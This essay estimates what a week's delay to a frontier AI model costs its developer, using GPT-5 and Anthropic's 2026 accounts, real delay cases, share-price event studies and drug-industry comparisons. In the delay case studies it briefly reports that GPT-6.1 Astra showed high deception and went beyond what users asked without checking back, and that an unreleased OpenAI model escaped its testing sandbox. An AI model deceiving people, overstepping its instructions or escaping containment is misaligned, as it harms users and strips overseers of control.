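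Summer vacations probably explain the dip in August better than they explain the slow quarter. Stevens found that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, so AI use depends heavily on people being at work. Spending per employee among the top 1% of businesses fell 13% in August and rose 11.7% in September. But SaaStr estimates that an August dip would have to be about 2.5 times the size of the Christmas one to account for the entire shortfall. If vacations had caused the slowdown, growth should have returned in the fall, yet businesses on Ramp increased their spending on Anthropic's tokens by only 0.5% in October, compared with 2.1% for OpenAI's.

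Blodget also suggests that Anthropic may have been unable to meet demand. Anthropic's heavy use of short-term computing supports this, but its computing bill rose 77% in the quarter, much faster than revenue. A company that is turning customers away has little reason to cut prices. A shortage may have held back sales for some weeks, especially if research used many of the new machines, but it doesn't explain the weak October.

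Even if better rival models caused the entire $1.4 billion shortfall, they cost Anthropic about 8% of its revenue over three months, or about 14% if it would otherwise have kept growing 18% a month after July. Its total revenue still grew, but Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 contributed to that growth, and sales of its existing models may have been close to flat by September. For a delay of a few weeks, it is reasonable to start by assuming that revenue without the new model would stay flat, unless there is a specific reason to expect a fall, such as a large customer that is about to leave.

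## Two worked estimates: GPT-5 and Anthropic in 2026

Delaying GPT-5 by a week in August 2025 would probably have cost OpenAI between $5 million and $30 million in gross profit. For Anthropic in late 2026, a week's delay might cost between about $45 million and $600 million, and the high figure applies only if every later release slips too. The GPT-5 estimate relies on an outside reconstruction of OpenAI's finances, while Anthropic has filed quarterly accounts with US regulators. The amount of revenue that depends on the new model is the hardest number to estimate in both cases.

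### GPT-5's accounts

Sevilla and colleagues, working with the newsletter Exponential View, estimated what OpenAI earned and spent while GPT-5 was its flagship. Their estimate covers the period from August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to December 11, when it released GPT-5.2. They treated GPT-5.1, released in between, as part of the same model.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 127 days (18.1 weeks) | Reported release dates; assumes GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 count as one model |
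| Revenue | $6 billion | Estimated from reported figures for July and the end of the year |
| Computing to answer requests | $4 billion | Estimated from reported totals for 2025 |
| Staff | $1 billion | Estimated; assumes 40% of staff pay went to running models |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion | Estimated; assumes spending grew in line with revenue from 2024 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion | Estimated; assumes 1.6 to 2 times the 2024 level |
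| Research and development before launch | $5 billion | Estimated; assumes work on GPT-5 began four months earlier |

The $6 billion revenue figure is based on two reports. OpenAI had its first month above $1 billion in July 2025, and by the end of the year it was earning more than $20 billion a year, or about $1.7 billion a month. Sevilla and colleagues assumed steady growth between the two, averaging about $1.5 billion a month. A smooth curve through exactly $1 billion and $1.7 billion gives a total closer to $5.5 billion, but OpenAI's revenue was above both figures, so $6 billion is reasonable. Some of their notes still use an earlier figure of $6.1 billion.

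Sevilla and colleagues estimated the cost of serving customers from OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion and its reported gross margin of 33%, which together imply that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion running its models that year. OpenAI earned about 47% of the year's revenue in GPT-5's months, so they assigned those months the same share of the spending, about $4.1 billion. They then added $0.2 billion for servers and networking equipment.

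The estimated gross margin is about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. Sevilla and colleagues adopted this figure in March 2026, when new information led them to raise their estimate of serving costs. After paying for staff, marketing and administration, OpenAI roughly broke even on running GPT-5, not counting research spending.

GPT-5 therefore didn't recover its development costs. It earned about $2 billion in gross profit, while OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development in the four months before its release. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 together also fell short. By the end of February 2026, they had earned about $4 billion in gross profit and had cost over $7 billion to develop.

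The $5 billion is a rough figure because research can't be cleanly assigned to one model. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models probably contributed to GPT-5, which would raise the cost, and some of the work on GPT-5 will help later models, which would lower it. Whatever the exact figure, it isn't part of the cost of a delay.

### The most a week could have cost

Dividing $6 billion by 18.1 weeks gives about $330 million of revenue a week, or about $100 million of gross profit at a 30% margin. This is roughly the most that a one-week delay to GPT-5 alone could have cost OpenAI, because it assumes that OpenAI would have earned nothing without GPT-5, when in fact people were already paying for ChatGPT.

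The average covers a period in which OpenAI's revenue rose from about $230 million a week in July to about $390 million a week in December, so the revenue lost to a delay depends on whether it removes an early week or a late one. Sevilla and colleagues attribute GPT-5's short tenure to competition, and they mention that GPT-5.2 was allegedly the product of a "code red" effort to respond to rivals. OpenAI would probably have released GPT-5.2 in December even if GPT-5 had come out a week late, so the delay would have shortened GPT-5's time as flagship.

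The 30% margin needs two corrections, which pull in opposite directions:

- **Free users.** A delay that lost some paying customers wouldn't have saved the 40% to 50% of serving costs that OpenAI spent on people who paid nothing. Counting only the cost of serving paying customers raises the margin to between 60% and 67%, and the ceiling to between $200 million and $220 million a week.
- **Microsoft's share.** OpenAI hands about 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, although neither company has confirmed the rate. Sevilla and colleagues leave this payment out of the gross margin because it only divides the profit between the two companies. But OpenAI doesn't owe Microsoft a share of sales it never makes. Subtracting the payment from the 30% margin leaves 10%, or about $33 million a week.

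With both corrections, the ceiling is about $130 million to $155 million a week. The payments Microsoft makes to OpenAI in return would change this again. The estimates below use the simpler 30%.

### What GPT-5 added

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the $330 million a week depended on GPT-5, but we can make a rough estimate from revenue growth. If revenue had stayed at July's $1 billion a month, OpenAI would have earned about $4.2 billion during GPT-5's tenure. It earned about $1.8 billion more, which was 30% of the total. Crediting GPT-5 with all of this growth is a sensible high case.

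The low case comes from OpenAI's growth trend. Its revenue was tripling each year, and at that pace $1 billion a month in July would have become $1.58 billion by December. The actual figure was about $1.7 billion, so the trend accounts for more than four-fifths of the growth. The rest is about 5% of revenue over the tenure.

But the trend depended on OpenAI releasing better models, and it might have faltered without GPT-5. A middle case of 15% attributes half the growth to GPT-5. All three shares are assumptions, and the table applies them to a one-week delay.

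| Case | Share of revenue GPT-5 added | Lost revenue | Lost gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | $17 million | $5 million |
| Middle | 15% | $50 million | $15 million |
| High | 30% | $99 million | $30 million |
| Ceiling | 100% | $331 million | $99 million |

The high case could still be too low, because it assumes that revenue wouldn't have fallen below July's level during the delay.

### Each model as its own company

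Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a more favorable way of looking at a model's finances, which he explained in an interview with the podcaster Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In his example, whose numbers he made up, each model is profitable even though the company loses money. The company spends $1 billion one year to train a model. The next year, the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so it makes $2 billion after training costs. But the company also spends $10 billion that year training the next model, so it loses $7 billion overall.

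Patel objected that a company has to keep training new models to have anything worth selling. If it stopped, it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Amodei replied that spending on training will eventually level off. That would end the losses caused by each model costing far more than the last, but every model would still have to sell for long enough to cover the cost of training it.

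Amodei's example assumes that the model sells for a full year. The table shows the model's profit after its $1 billion training cost if it sells for less time, and if GPT-5's estimated margin replaces the example's 75%. These figures assume that sales are even through the year and stop when a successor arrives.

| Tenure | Profit at a 75% margin | Profit at a 30% margin |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $2.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
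| 127 days, as for GPT-5 | $0.04 billion | −$0.58 billion |
| 65 days, the average for OpenAI's recent flagships | −$0.47 billion | −$0.79 billion |

If Amodei's model were replaced as quickly as GPT-5 was, it would barely break even at the higher margin. The table somewhat underestimates returns, because old models keep some customers after a successor arrives.

GPT-5 is an imperfect test of Amodei's argument because his $1 billion is the cost of training one model, while the $5 billion for GPT-5 covers all of OpenAI's research spending in those months, including failed experiments. Still, GPT-5 had only 18 weeks, and at $100 million a week it would have needed about 50 to earn back $5 billion.

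Each week of sales also matters more to a model's total profit when its tenure is short. Amodei's example model earns about $58 million of gross profit a week. If it has 127 days before a successor arrives on a fixed date, a one-week delay turns a $44 million profit into a $14 million loss. With a full year of sales, the same delay would reduce its $2 billion profit by only 3%.

But Amodei treats the model as its own company, which leaves out sales of older models. Those sales would let OpenAI and Anthropic keep much of the $58 million, so his method gives an upper bound on the cost of a week's delay.

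### Anthropic if the whole schedule slips

Anthropic's accounts allow a different calculation, which estimates the effect of all the company's growth arriving a week late. The starting figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the updated prospectus for its stock market listing. Rijo notes that its third-quarter accounts are unaudited.

| Input | Value | Basis |
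|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16,956 million | Reported |
| Starting weekly revenue | $1,304 million | Calculated by dividing by 13 weeks |
| Growth | 3% a week | Calculated from reported growth of 47% over the quarter; assumes it continues |
| Period | 26 weeks | Assumed |
| Share of growth that depends on new models | 100%, then lower | Assumed |
| Gross margin | 40% | Estimated |

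A growth rate of 3% a week compounds to 47% over 13 weeks. If every release slips by one week, Anthropic earns in each week what it would otherwise have earned the week before.

| Week | Revenue on schedule ($m) | Revenue one week late ($m) | Gap ($m) | Total lost so far ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,343 | 1,304 | 39 | 39 |
| 4 | 1,468 | 1,425 | 43 | 164 |
| 13 | 1,915 | 1,859 | 56 | 611 |
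| 26 | 2,812 | 2,730 | 82 | 1,508 |

The earlier formula for a schedule that slips gives the same total:

C = R₀(1.03²⁶ − 1) = $1,304 million × 1.157 ≈ $1.5 billion

Here R₀ is the starting weekly revenue. The loss exceeds a week of current revenue because Anthropic stays a week behind for half a year, and the revenue gap widens as the company grows. A six-week delay would cost about $7.9 billion over the same 26 weeks. That is less than six times the loss from a one-week delay, because each extra week of delay removes a slightly less profitable week from the end of the period.

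The same method gives a higher figure when applied to all of OpenAI's revenue growth instead of GPT-5 alone. OpenAI's weekly revenue rose by about $160 million between July and December 2025. If all of that growth had come a week later, OpenAI would have lost about $160 million of revenue and just under $50 million of gross profit, compared with $30 million in the high case for GPT-5.

### How fast Anthropic is growing

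Growth of 3% a week may be too high an assumption. Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, First Read* (2026) that the third quarter was the first in which Anthropic's revenue grew by fewer dollars than in the quarter before. If quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, weekly revenue rises by about $32 million each week. A one-week slip then costs about $830 million over 26 weeks, a little over half the estimate at 3% growth.

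The monthly growth figures give a wider range of costs. At SaaStr's estimate of 3% to 4% a month for August and September, or about 0.8% a week, the slip costs $300 million. At Anthropic's growth of 18% a month from May to July, it costs $2.2 billion. Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

The starting point is uncertain too. The $1.3 billion is a weekly average for the quarter, and a company growing by 3% every week would have reached about $1.57 billion a week by the end of September. Starting from that higher figure raises the estimated cost to $1.8 billion. But if growth nearly stopped in August, the average is close to what Anthropic was earning each week in late September.

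### How much of the growth needs new models

The $1.5 billion figure assumes that Anthropic can't grow at all without new models, which one statistic seems to support. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, and concludes that new models seem key to spurring growth.

However, a customer who upgrades from an old Claude model to a new one adds to that 80% without adding any growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by $12.2 billion, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third. If 80% of third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months, those models brought in about $13.6 billion. At least $1.3 billion of that must have replaced sales of older models.

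Some of the other $12.2 billion in growth would have happened without the new models. Spending by a customer who joined in August and chose Opus 5 counts as new-model revenue, even if they would have been content with Opus 4.8.

The share of growth that depends on new models is therefore an assumption. If the share is half, delaying the whole release schedule by a week costs about $750 million in revenue, and if it is a fifth, about $300 million.

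### From revenue to gross profit

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, and Sacra puts the third quarter at $1.72. These ratios include the cost of training, so they don't give a gross margin.

At a 40% gross margin, the middle of the 30% to 50% range, the $1.5 billion of lost revenue is about $600 million of lost gross profit.

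Anthropic's reported spending on serving tokens implies an 85% margin, which is also the figure in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. At that margin, the loss would be nearly $1.3 billion.

Sales through other companies' cloud services lower the estimate. Anthropic counts everything customers pay through Amazon, Microsoft and Google as its own revenue and records the cloud companies' cut as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That cut doesn't reduce gross profit, but Anthropic wouldn't have to pay it on a lost sale. Suppose a quarter of sales go through the cloud companies, which keep 20% of that revenue. Anthropic then saves another five cents on each dollar of lost revenue, and the estimate falls from $600 million to about $530 million.

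In another of Amodei's made-up examples, a company buys $100 billion of computing for the year. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half for training, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If revenue comes in $15 billion lower, the company can't cancel any of the computing, so its profit falls by the full $15 billion. But it can now use $5 billion of spare computing for research. Counting the loss as $10 billion of gross profit is right only if that research is worth the $5 billion the computing cost.

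### Lower cases for Anthropic

The estimate is much lower if Anthropic can still release the next model on its original date. The delay then reduces revenue only until that model arrives, when revenue returns to its planned path. Anthropic's Opus models have averaged about 12 weeks as the flagship. The table shows the cost of a one-week delay under each assumption, with growth of 3% a week and a 40% margin.

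| Later releases | Share of growth that depends on new models | Lost revenue | Lost gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All slip by a week, over 26 weeks | 100% | $1,508 million | $603 million |
| All slip by a week, over 26 weeks | 50% | $754 million | $302 million |
| All slip by a week, over 26 weeks | 20% | $302 million | $121 million |
| Next model arrives on time, after 12 weeks | 100% | $555 million | $222 million |
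| Next model arrives on time, after 12 weeks | 50% | $278 million | $111 million |
| Next model arrives on time, after 12 weeks | 20% | $111 million | $44 million |

The last three rows apply to a finished model that Anthropic's researchers can use during the extra testing. The middle estimate of the three is $111 million, about 21% of the $520 million in gross profit that Anthropic makes in a week at a 40% margin. GPT-5's middle estimate was 15% of OpenAI's weekly gross profit.

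The first three rows apply to a delay that also holds up the next model. If the top row covered a full year instead of 26 weeks, the lost revenue would be $4.8 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

### Which inputs matter most

The last table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. For GPT-5, the starting point is the middle case of $15 million. For Anthropic, it is the $302 million case, in which every release slips and half the growth depends on new models.

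Better revenue data would barely improve either estimate. For GPT-5, the choice of which costs to subtract matters about as much as the share of revenue that the model added. OpenAI could settle the question of costs from its own books, but estimating the added revenue would still require a forecast of sales without GPT-5. For Anthropic, the largest uncertainty is how long the company would stay behind schedule.

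| Estimate | Input | Range tried | Lost gross profit from a one-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Costs subtracted from revenue | 10% margin (after Microsoft's share) to 67% (paying customers only) | $5 million to $33 million |
| GPT-5 | Share of revenue GPT-5 added | 5% to 30% | $5 million to $30 million |
| GPT-5 | Gross margin as Sevilla and colleagues define it | 25% to 45% | $12 million to $22 million |
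| GPT-5 | Revenue during its tenure | $5.5 billion to $6.1 billion | $14 million to $15 million |
| Anthropic | Time before the company catches up | 12 to 52 weeks | $111 million to $952 million |
| Anthropic | Share of growth that depends on new models | 20% to 100% | $121 million to $603 million |
| Anthropic | Growth rate | 0.8% to 3.9% a week | $60 million to $441 million |
| Anthropic | Gross margin | 30% to 50% | $226 million to $377 million |
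| Anthropic | Starting weekly revenue | $1.30 billion to $1.57 billion | $302 million to $363 million |

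## Checking the estimates against real delays

Three delays have enough public detail to compare with these estimates: Anthropic's first Claude model in 2022, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and an Anthropic training run in November 2026. None caused a loss that outsiders can measure. This is unsurprising for the two recent cases, because a few weeks' delay at a fast-growing company would look like slightly slower growth, and nobody can observe the sales it would have made without the delay.

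### The first Claude

Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months. In an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said Anthropic had been unsure how safe such a new technology was and whether it wanted to be the company that started a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

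If Anthropic had released Claude six months earlier, in September 2022 instead of March 2023, Claude could have had the market almost to itself for about two months. Amodei thinks Anthropic arguably had a chance to "seize the ChatGPT moment" and that waiting had "real commercial consequences".

The formulas for the cost of a delay fit this case badly. Anthropic had no older model to sell, so any profit from Claude would have been incremental. But there was little profit to make at first, since even ChatGPT had no paid version until February 2023. If the delay was expensive, most of the cost came later, from people who tried ChatGPT first and never left. The formulas don't include that loss.

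Anthropic recovered, at least among businesses. Its annualized revenue reached $65 billion in July 2026, when OpenAI's was on track for a little over $40 billion, although Anthropic's figure includes the share that cloud companies take. ChatGPT remains the better-known consumer product. A two-month head start would probably have mattered most with consumers, though an early Claude might also have failed.

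Amodei was answering a question about whether Anthropic's mission was just marketing, so he had a reason to present the delay as a sacrifice. The delay seems real, but he gave no figure for the loss, so we can't use it to calibrate an estimate in dollars per week.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

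OpenAI and its rivals kept releasing other models in the meantime.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| September 3 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI releases the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirms that it has dropped GPT-6.1 Astra |
| By mid-November | OpenAI releases the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra |
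| November 4 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but customers had to wait until November 17 for a better Astra, GPT-6.2. That was 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended date in October. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been a repaired GPT-6.1 Astra or the next model in line. In either case, OpenAI lost whatever extra profit GPT-6.1 Astra would have made during the delay.

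The delay could have cost OpenAI between 31% and 77% of the profit GPT-6.1 Astra would have added during its time as the flagship. This range assumes that the model would have been the flagship for 65 days, the recent average for OpenAI, and that its advantage would have shrunk by 5% a week from the planned release date.

The real loss was probably smaller. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra as part of a push to offer flagship-level intelligence at a fraction of the cost, so some customers who wanted a better model could buy one from OpenAI anyway. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan because Astra was using so much capacity. If the shortage lasted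 into October, a better Astra would have attracted customers OpenAI couldn't serve, unless the new model also needed less computing per task.

The spending data show no sign that customers left OpenAI in large numbers. Businesses on Ramp increased their spending on OpenAI's tokens by 2.1% in October, more than on Anthropic's. But the cancellation may still have cost OpenAI revenue. If GPT-6.1 Astra had arrived in the middle of October and immediately raised spending by 15% (the share of revenue in the middle case for GPT-5), OpenAI's growth for the month would have been about 10%. Outsiders can't tell from the 2.1% figure whether that much growth was possible.

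The delay is also hard to see in the release calendar. *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, counts 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. That is only 10 days longer than OpenAI's average flagship tenure, so the gap would look fairly normal to someone who didn't know about the cancelled model.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost, though Fable's results exclude nine tasks that used a fallback model.

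Keverenge reports that early testers praised the model for finding problems that others missed, but complained of unproductive loops, abandoned assignments and confusing summaries. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, which some reviewers had missed. Weak early sales would therefore be poor evidence of the cost of the delay, because customers may not have liked the model. There was some pent-up demand, as 钛媒体 describes countless users pressing OpenAI to release it. Any of them who postponed a purchase instead of going to Anthropic reduced OpenAI's loss.

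OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so the only market evidence is its fundraising. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. The report attributes the cut to the disappointing price of Anthropic's share sale and to investors' worries about OpenAI's valuation and ability to raise cash. It doesn't mention the cancelled model.

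### Anthropic's six-week training delay

Anthropic's latest delay affects an earlier stage of model development. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior fits human values and intentions.

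The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic hasn't trained yet, though some coverage called it a delay to a release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says that Anthropic is holding back a model from the public and limiting its use by employees. Amodei mentions pauses of that kind in his essay, but as separate decisions.

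The release may therefore slip by more or less than six weeks, depending on how January's review goes and how much time Anthropic makes up later. Waiting may also improve the model. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025 that the cost of producing a given level of intelligence was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, six weeks of further research would make the same computing budget about 17% more effective. The rate may have changed since then, but this gain would offset part of the loss.

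Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Epoch AI's index supports his view. The top model held that position for 52 days on average, so a 42-day delay could use up most of a typical lead. Progress also seems to have sped up. Ortutay cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On that measure, six weeks in late 2026 would bring about as much progress as 12 weeks in late 2025.

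It is far too early for any effect on revenue. Anthropic is still selling Fable 5.2, which it launched three weeks before the announcement, and the delayed model would have been months from release anyway. A training pause affects the models that come after the ones already in the pipeline. Earlier in the year, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment for testing it. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after that report.

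Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush quoted by MarketWatch, expects no "material impacts" on Anthropic's revenue unless the company extends its delays. A material loss for Anthropic would probably be in the hundreds of millions of dollars, so his forecast is compatible with all but the higher estimates in the previous section.

### Has Anthropic repeatedly given up revenue?

Amodei (2026) claims more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to stay true to its mission. The table lists the cases on record, except the restricted release of the model Claude Mythos Preview.

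| Decision | Evidence | Known size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back the first Claude, 2022 | Amodei's account | Six months; no dollar figure |
| Storing customers' data for 30 days on the most capable models, 2026 | Published policy; Microsoft told its staff to avoid Fable 5 | None published |
| Enforcing the usage policy against customers | Anthropic's prospectus | Violators provided 5% to 7% of revenue over nine months |
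| Pausing the general release of new models to improve misuse classifiers | Amodei's essay | None published |
| Limiting employees' use of a new model during testing | Amodei's essay | None published |
| Delaying pretraining, November 2026 | Amodei's essay | At least six weeks of training time |

Misuse classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the pause to improve them delayed "some model launches", but the quotation doesn't include the models' names or the length of the delays.

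The claim about revenue holds up reasonably well. Keeping customers' data and removing customers who break the rules both reduce sales. The prospectus's figure of 5% to 7% for rule-breaking customers measures what they paid, not what Anthropic lost by removing them. Arounian's view adds mild outside support, because he thinks investors already expect short delays given Anthropic's track record.

The main evidence that Anthropic gave up a substantial part of its lead is Amodei's own statement. Anthropic's release dates show little sign that it pushed back several launches in 2026. Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that, with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in between. The Opus flagships had lasted 82 days on average. Anthropic might still have released models faster without the pauses.

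Some of these decisions also brought commercial benefits. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and he suggests that customers sometimes respond similarly. A company that attracts better researchers by delaying a model recovers part of the cost of the delay. The formulas don't include this benefit, which would be very hard to measure.

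### How an event study works

To measure how a delay affects a share price, researchers use an event study, which compares the share's move on the day of an announcement with the move that the market's performance would predict:

AR = R − (α + βR_m)

AR is the abnormal return, R is the share's actual return that day, and R_m is the return on a market index. Researchers usually estimate α and β from a hundred or more days of earlier trading. β measures how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and α is its average daily return when the market is flat. If β is 1.5, α is zero and the market rises 2%, the expected return is 3%. If the share falls 1% instead, its abnormal return is −4%.

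One abnormal return is weak evidence of a delay's effect, since other news moves shares every day. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) dealt with this by averaging over 101 delays, and found an average fall of 5.25%. Suppose unrelated news typically moves each share by 3% a day. Chance alone would then move one company's shares by at least 5.25% on about one day in 12. Averaged over 101 unrelated companies, the typical error shrinks to 3% ÷ √101, or about 0.3%, which makes a fall of 5.25% almost impossible to explain by chance.

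Applying their average directly to an AI company would be a mistake. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion in November 2026, so a 5.25% fall would be over $50 billion. The highest estimate in the previous section implies a loss of about $3 billion in gross profit from a six-week slip. Part of the difference is that investors look further ahead than 26 weeks. Hendricks and Singhal's averages also suggest that the companies they studied were worth roughly $2 billion each, and companies of that size may have depended heavily on the late product. Investors also often take a delay as a sign that a product is in trouble, whereas Anthropic said that no specific problem was behind its decision.

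The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a closer match, since it revealed a fault in a nearly finished product. But OpenAI has no traded shares, so that test isn't possible.

### Anthropic's shares around November 30

Anthropic's shares gained $14.57 on the day it announced the delay, closing at $106.45, according to Ortutay. The table subtracts the return on the Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the shares on the exchange where Anthropic trades. This assumes that α is zero and β is one.

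| Date | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 27 (session before the announcement) | +10.98% | +2.31% | +8.7 points |
| November 30 (announcement) | +15.86% | +1.45% | +14.4 points |

The figures come from two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*. Taken literally, they would mean that delaying a training run raised Anthropic's value by more than $140 billion.

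A better explanation is that the share price was volatile anyway. Anthropic had listed on November 19 and traded for only six sessions before the announcement, far too few to estimate α and β. *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reported a 9% drop in early trading on November 24. *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* (Chittum, 2026) said the shares were still below their $83 offer price the next day. By December 2, they had traded as low as $73.85 and as high as $115.10.

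Other AI companies' shares moved in the same direction. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing to AI developers, fell 8% on November 24, almost as much as Anthropic. In the week to December 2 they gained 23% and 18%, while Anthropic gained 34% (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*). Anthropic's lead for the week was only 11 to 16 points when measured against those two companies instead of the Nasdaq.

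November 30 also brought a lot of other news:

- **Index funds.** MSCI, which compiles stock indexes that many funds copy, was about to add Anthropic after the close. Those funds had to buy the shares, and the share sale had put less than a tenth of the company on the market. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price was already up more than 3% before trading opened.
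- **Regulation and cybersecurity.** Amodei's essay proposed a framework for AI legislation, and MarketWatch mentions that investors were expecting a cybersecurity announcement.
- **OpenAI.** On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. If investors thought that rivals would slow down too, they had reason to expect Anthropic's delay to cost it less.

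An event study also measures only the effect of the unexpected part of an announcement. If investors already expected short delays from Anthropic, as Arounian suggests, the price had fallen by the expected cost of those delays before November 30, and confirming a delay would barely move it.

Even without these complications, the effect would be too small to see. A loss of $3 billion is about 0.3% of a company worth $1 trillion. If unrelated news moves the share price by 10% a day, it would take more than 4,000 similar announcements to distinguish that effect from chance. An effect could be visible in the share price if investors thought a delay would cost Anthropic a large part of its future profits. The price rose, which is weak evidence that they didn't expect this delay to cost that much.

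### What a day costs a drug company

Drug developers have debated the cost of delay for decades, and they have far more finished products to measure than AI developers do. For years, people in the industry cited figures of $600,000 to $8 million in lost sales per day, often with no source or an old one.

In 2024, the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development replaced earlier figures for the cost of delaying a drug with an estimate from data. It analyzed the sales of more than 600 drugs launched since 2000 and found that a day's delay costs about $500,000 in lost sales. It also estimated, from the budgets of about 400 clinical trials, that each extra day of a mid-stage or late-stage trial costs about $40,000 to run.

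The new estimate of lost sales, $500,000 a day, is 17% below the bottom of the old range and 94% below the top, which was $8 million a day. Those figures come to about $180 million and $2.9 billion a year, and only a very successful drug earns the larger amount. The $8 million figure may be right for a best seller, but people repeated it as though it applied to drugs in general, which helps to explain the gap.

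Even $500,000 is more an upper limit than an estimate of the cost of delay as defined here, because it measures sales without subtracting the cost of making and selling the drug or what the company might earn in the meantime from an older treatment for the same disease. The equivalent for GPT-5 is its average revenue of about $330 million a week, and the middle estimate of the gross profit lost to a week's delay was less than a twentieth of that.

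The lost sales also fall at different times. A delayed drug can lose a day of near-peak sales years later, just before its patent expires, while a delayed AI flagship is more likely to lose its best weeks at the start. The Tufts method would still transfer well to AI because it starts from the actual sales of many products. AI companies have sales figures for each of their own models but don't publish them.

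## Weighing the cost against what the extra weeks buy

A further week of safety work is worth its cost if the fall in the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, exceeds what the week costs:

Δp × H > c

Here Δp is how much the week lowers the probability of harm, H is the harm in dollars, and c is the cost of the week. Dividing c by H gives the smallest fall in probability that justifies waiting. If a week costs $100 million and the harm would be $200 billion, the break-even fall is 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. Across 2,000 releases like the planned one, the extra week would have to prevent at least one disaster on average.

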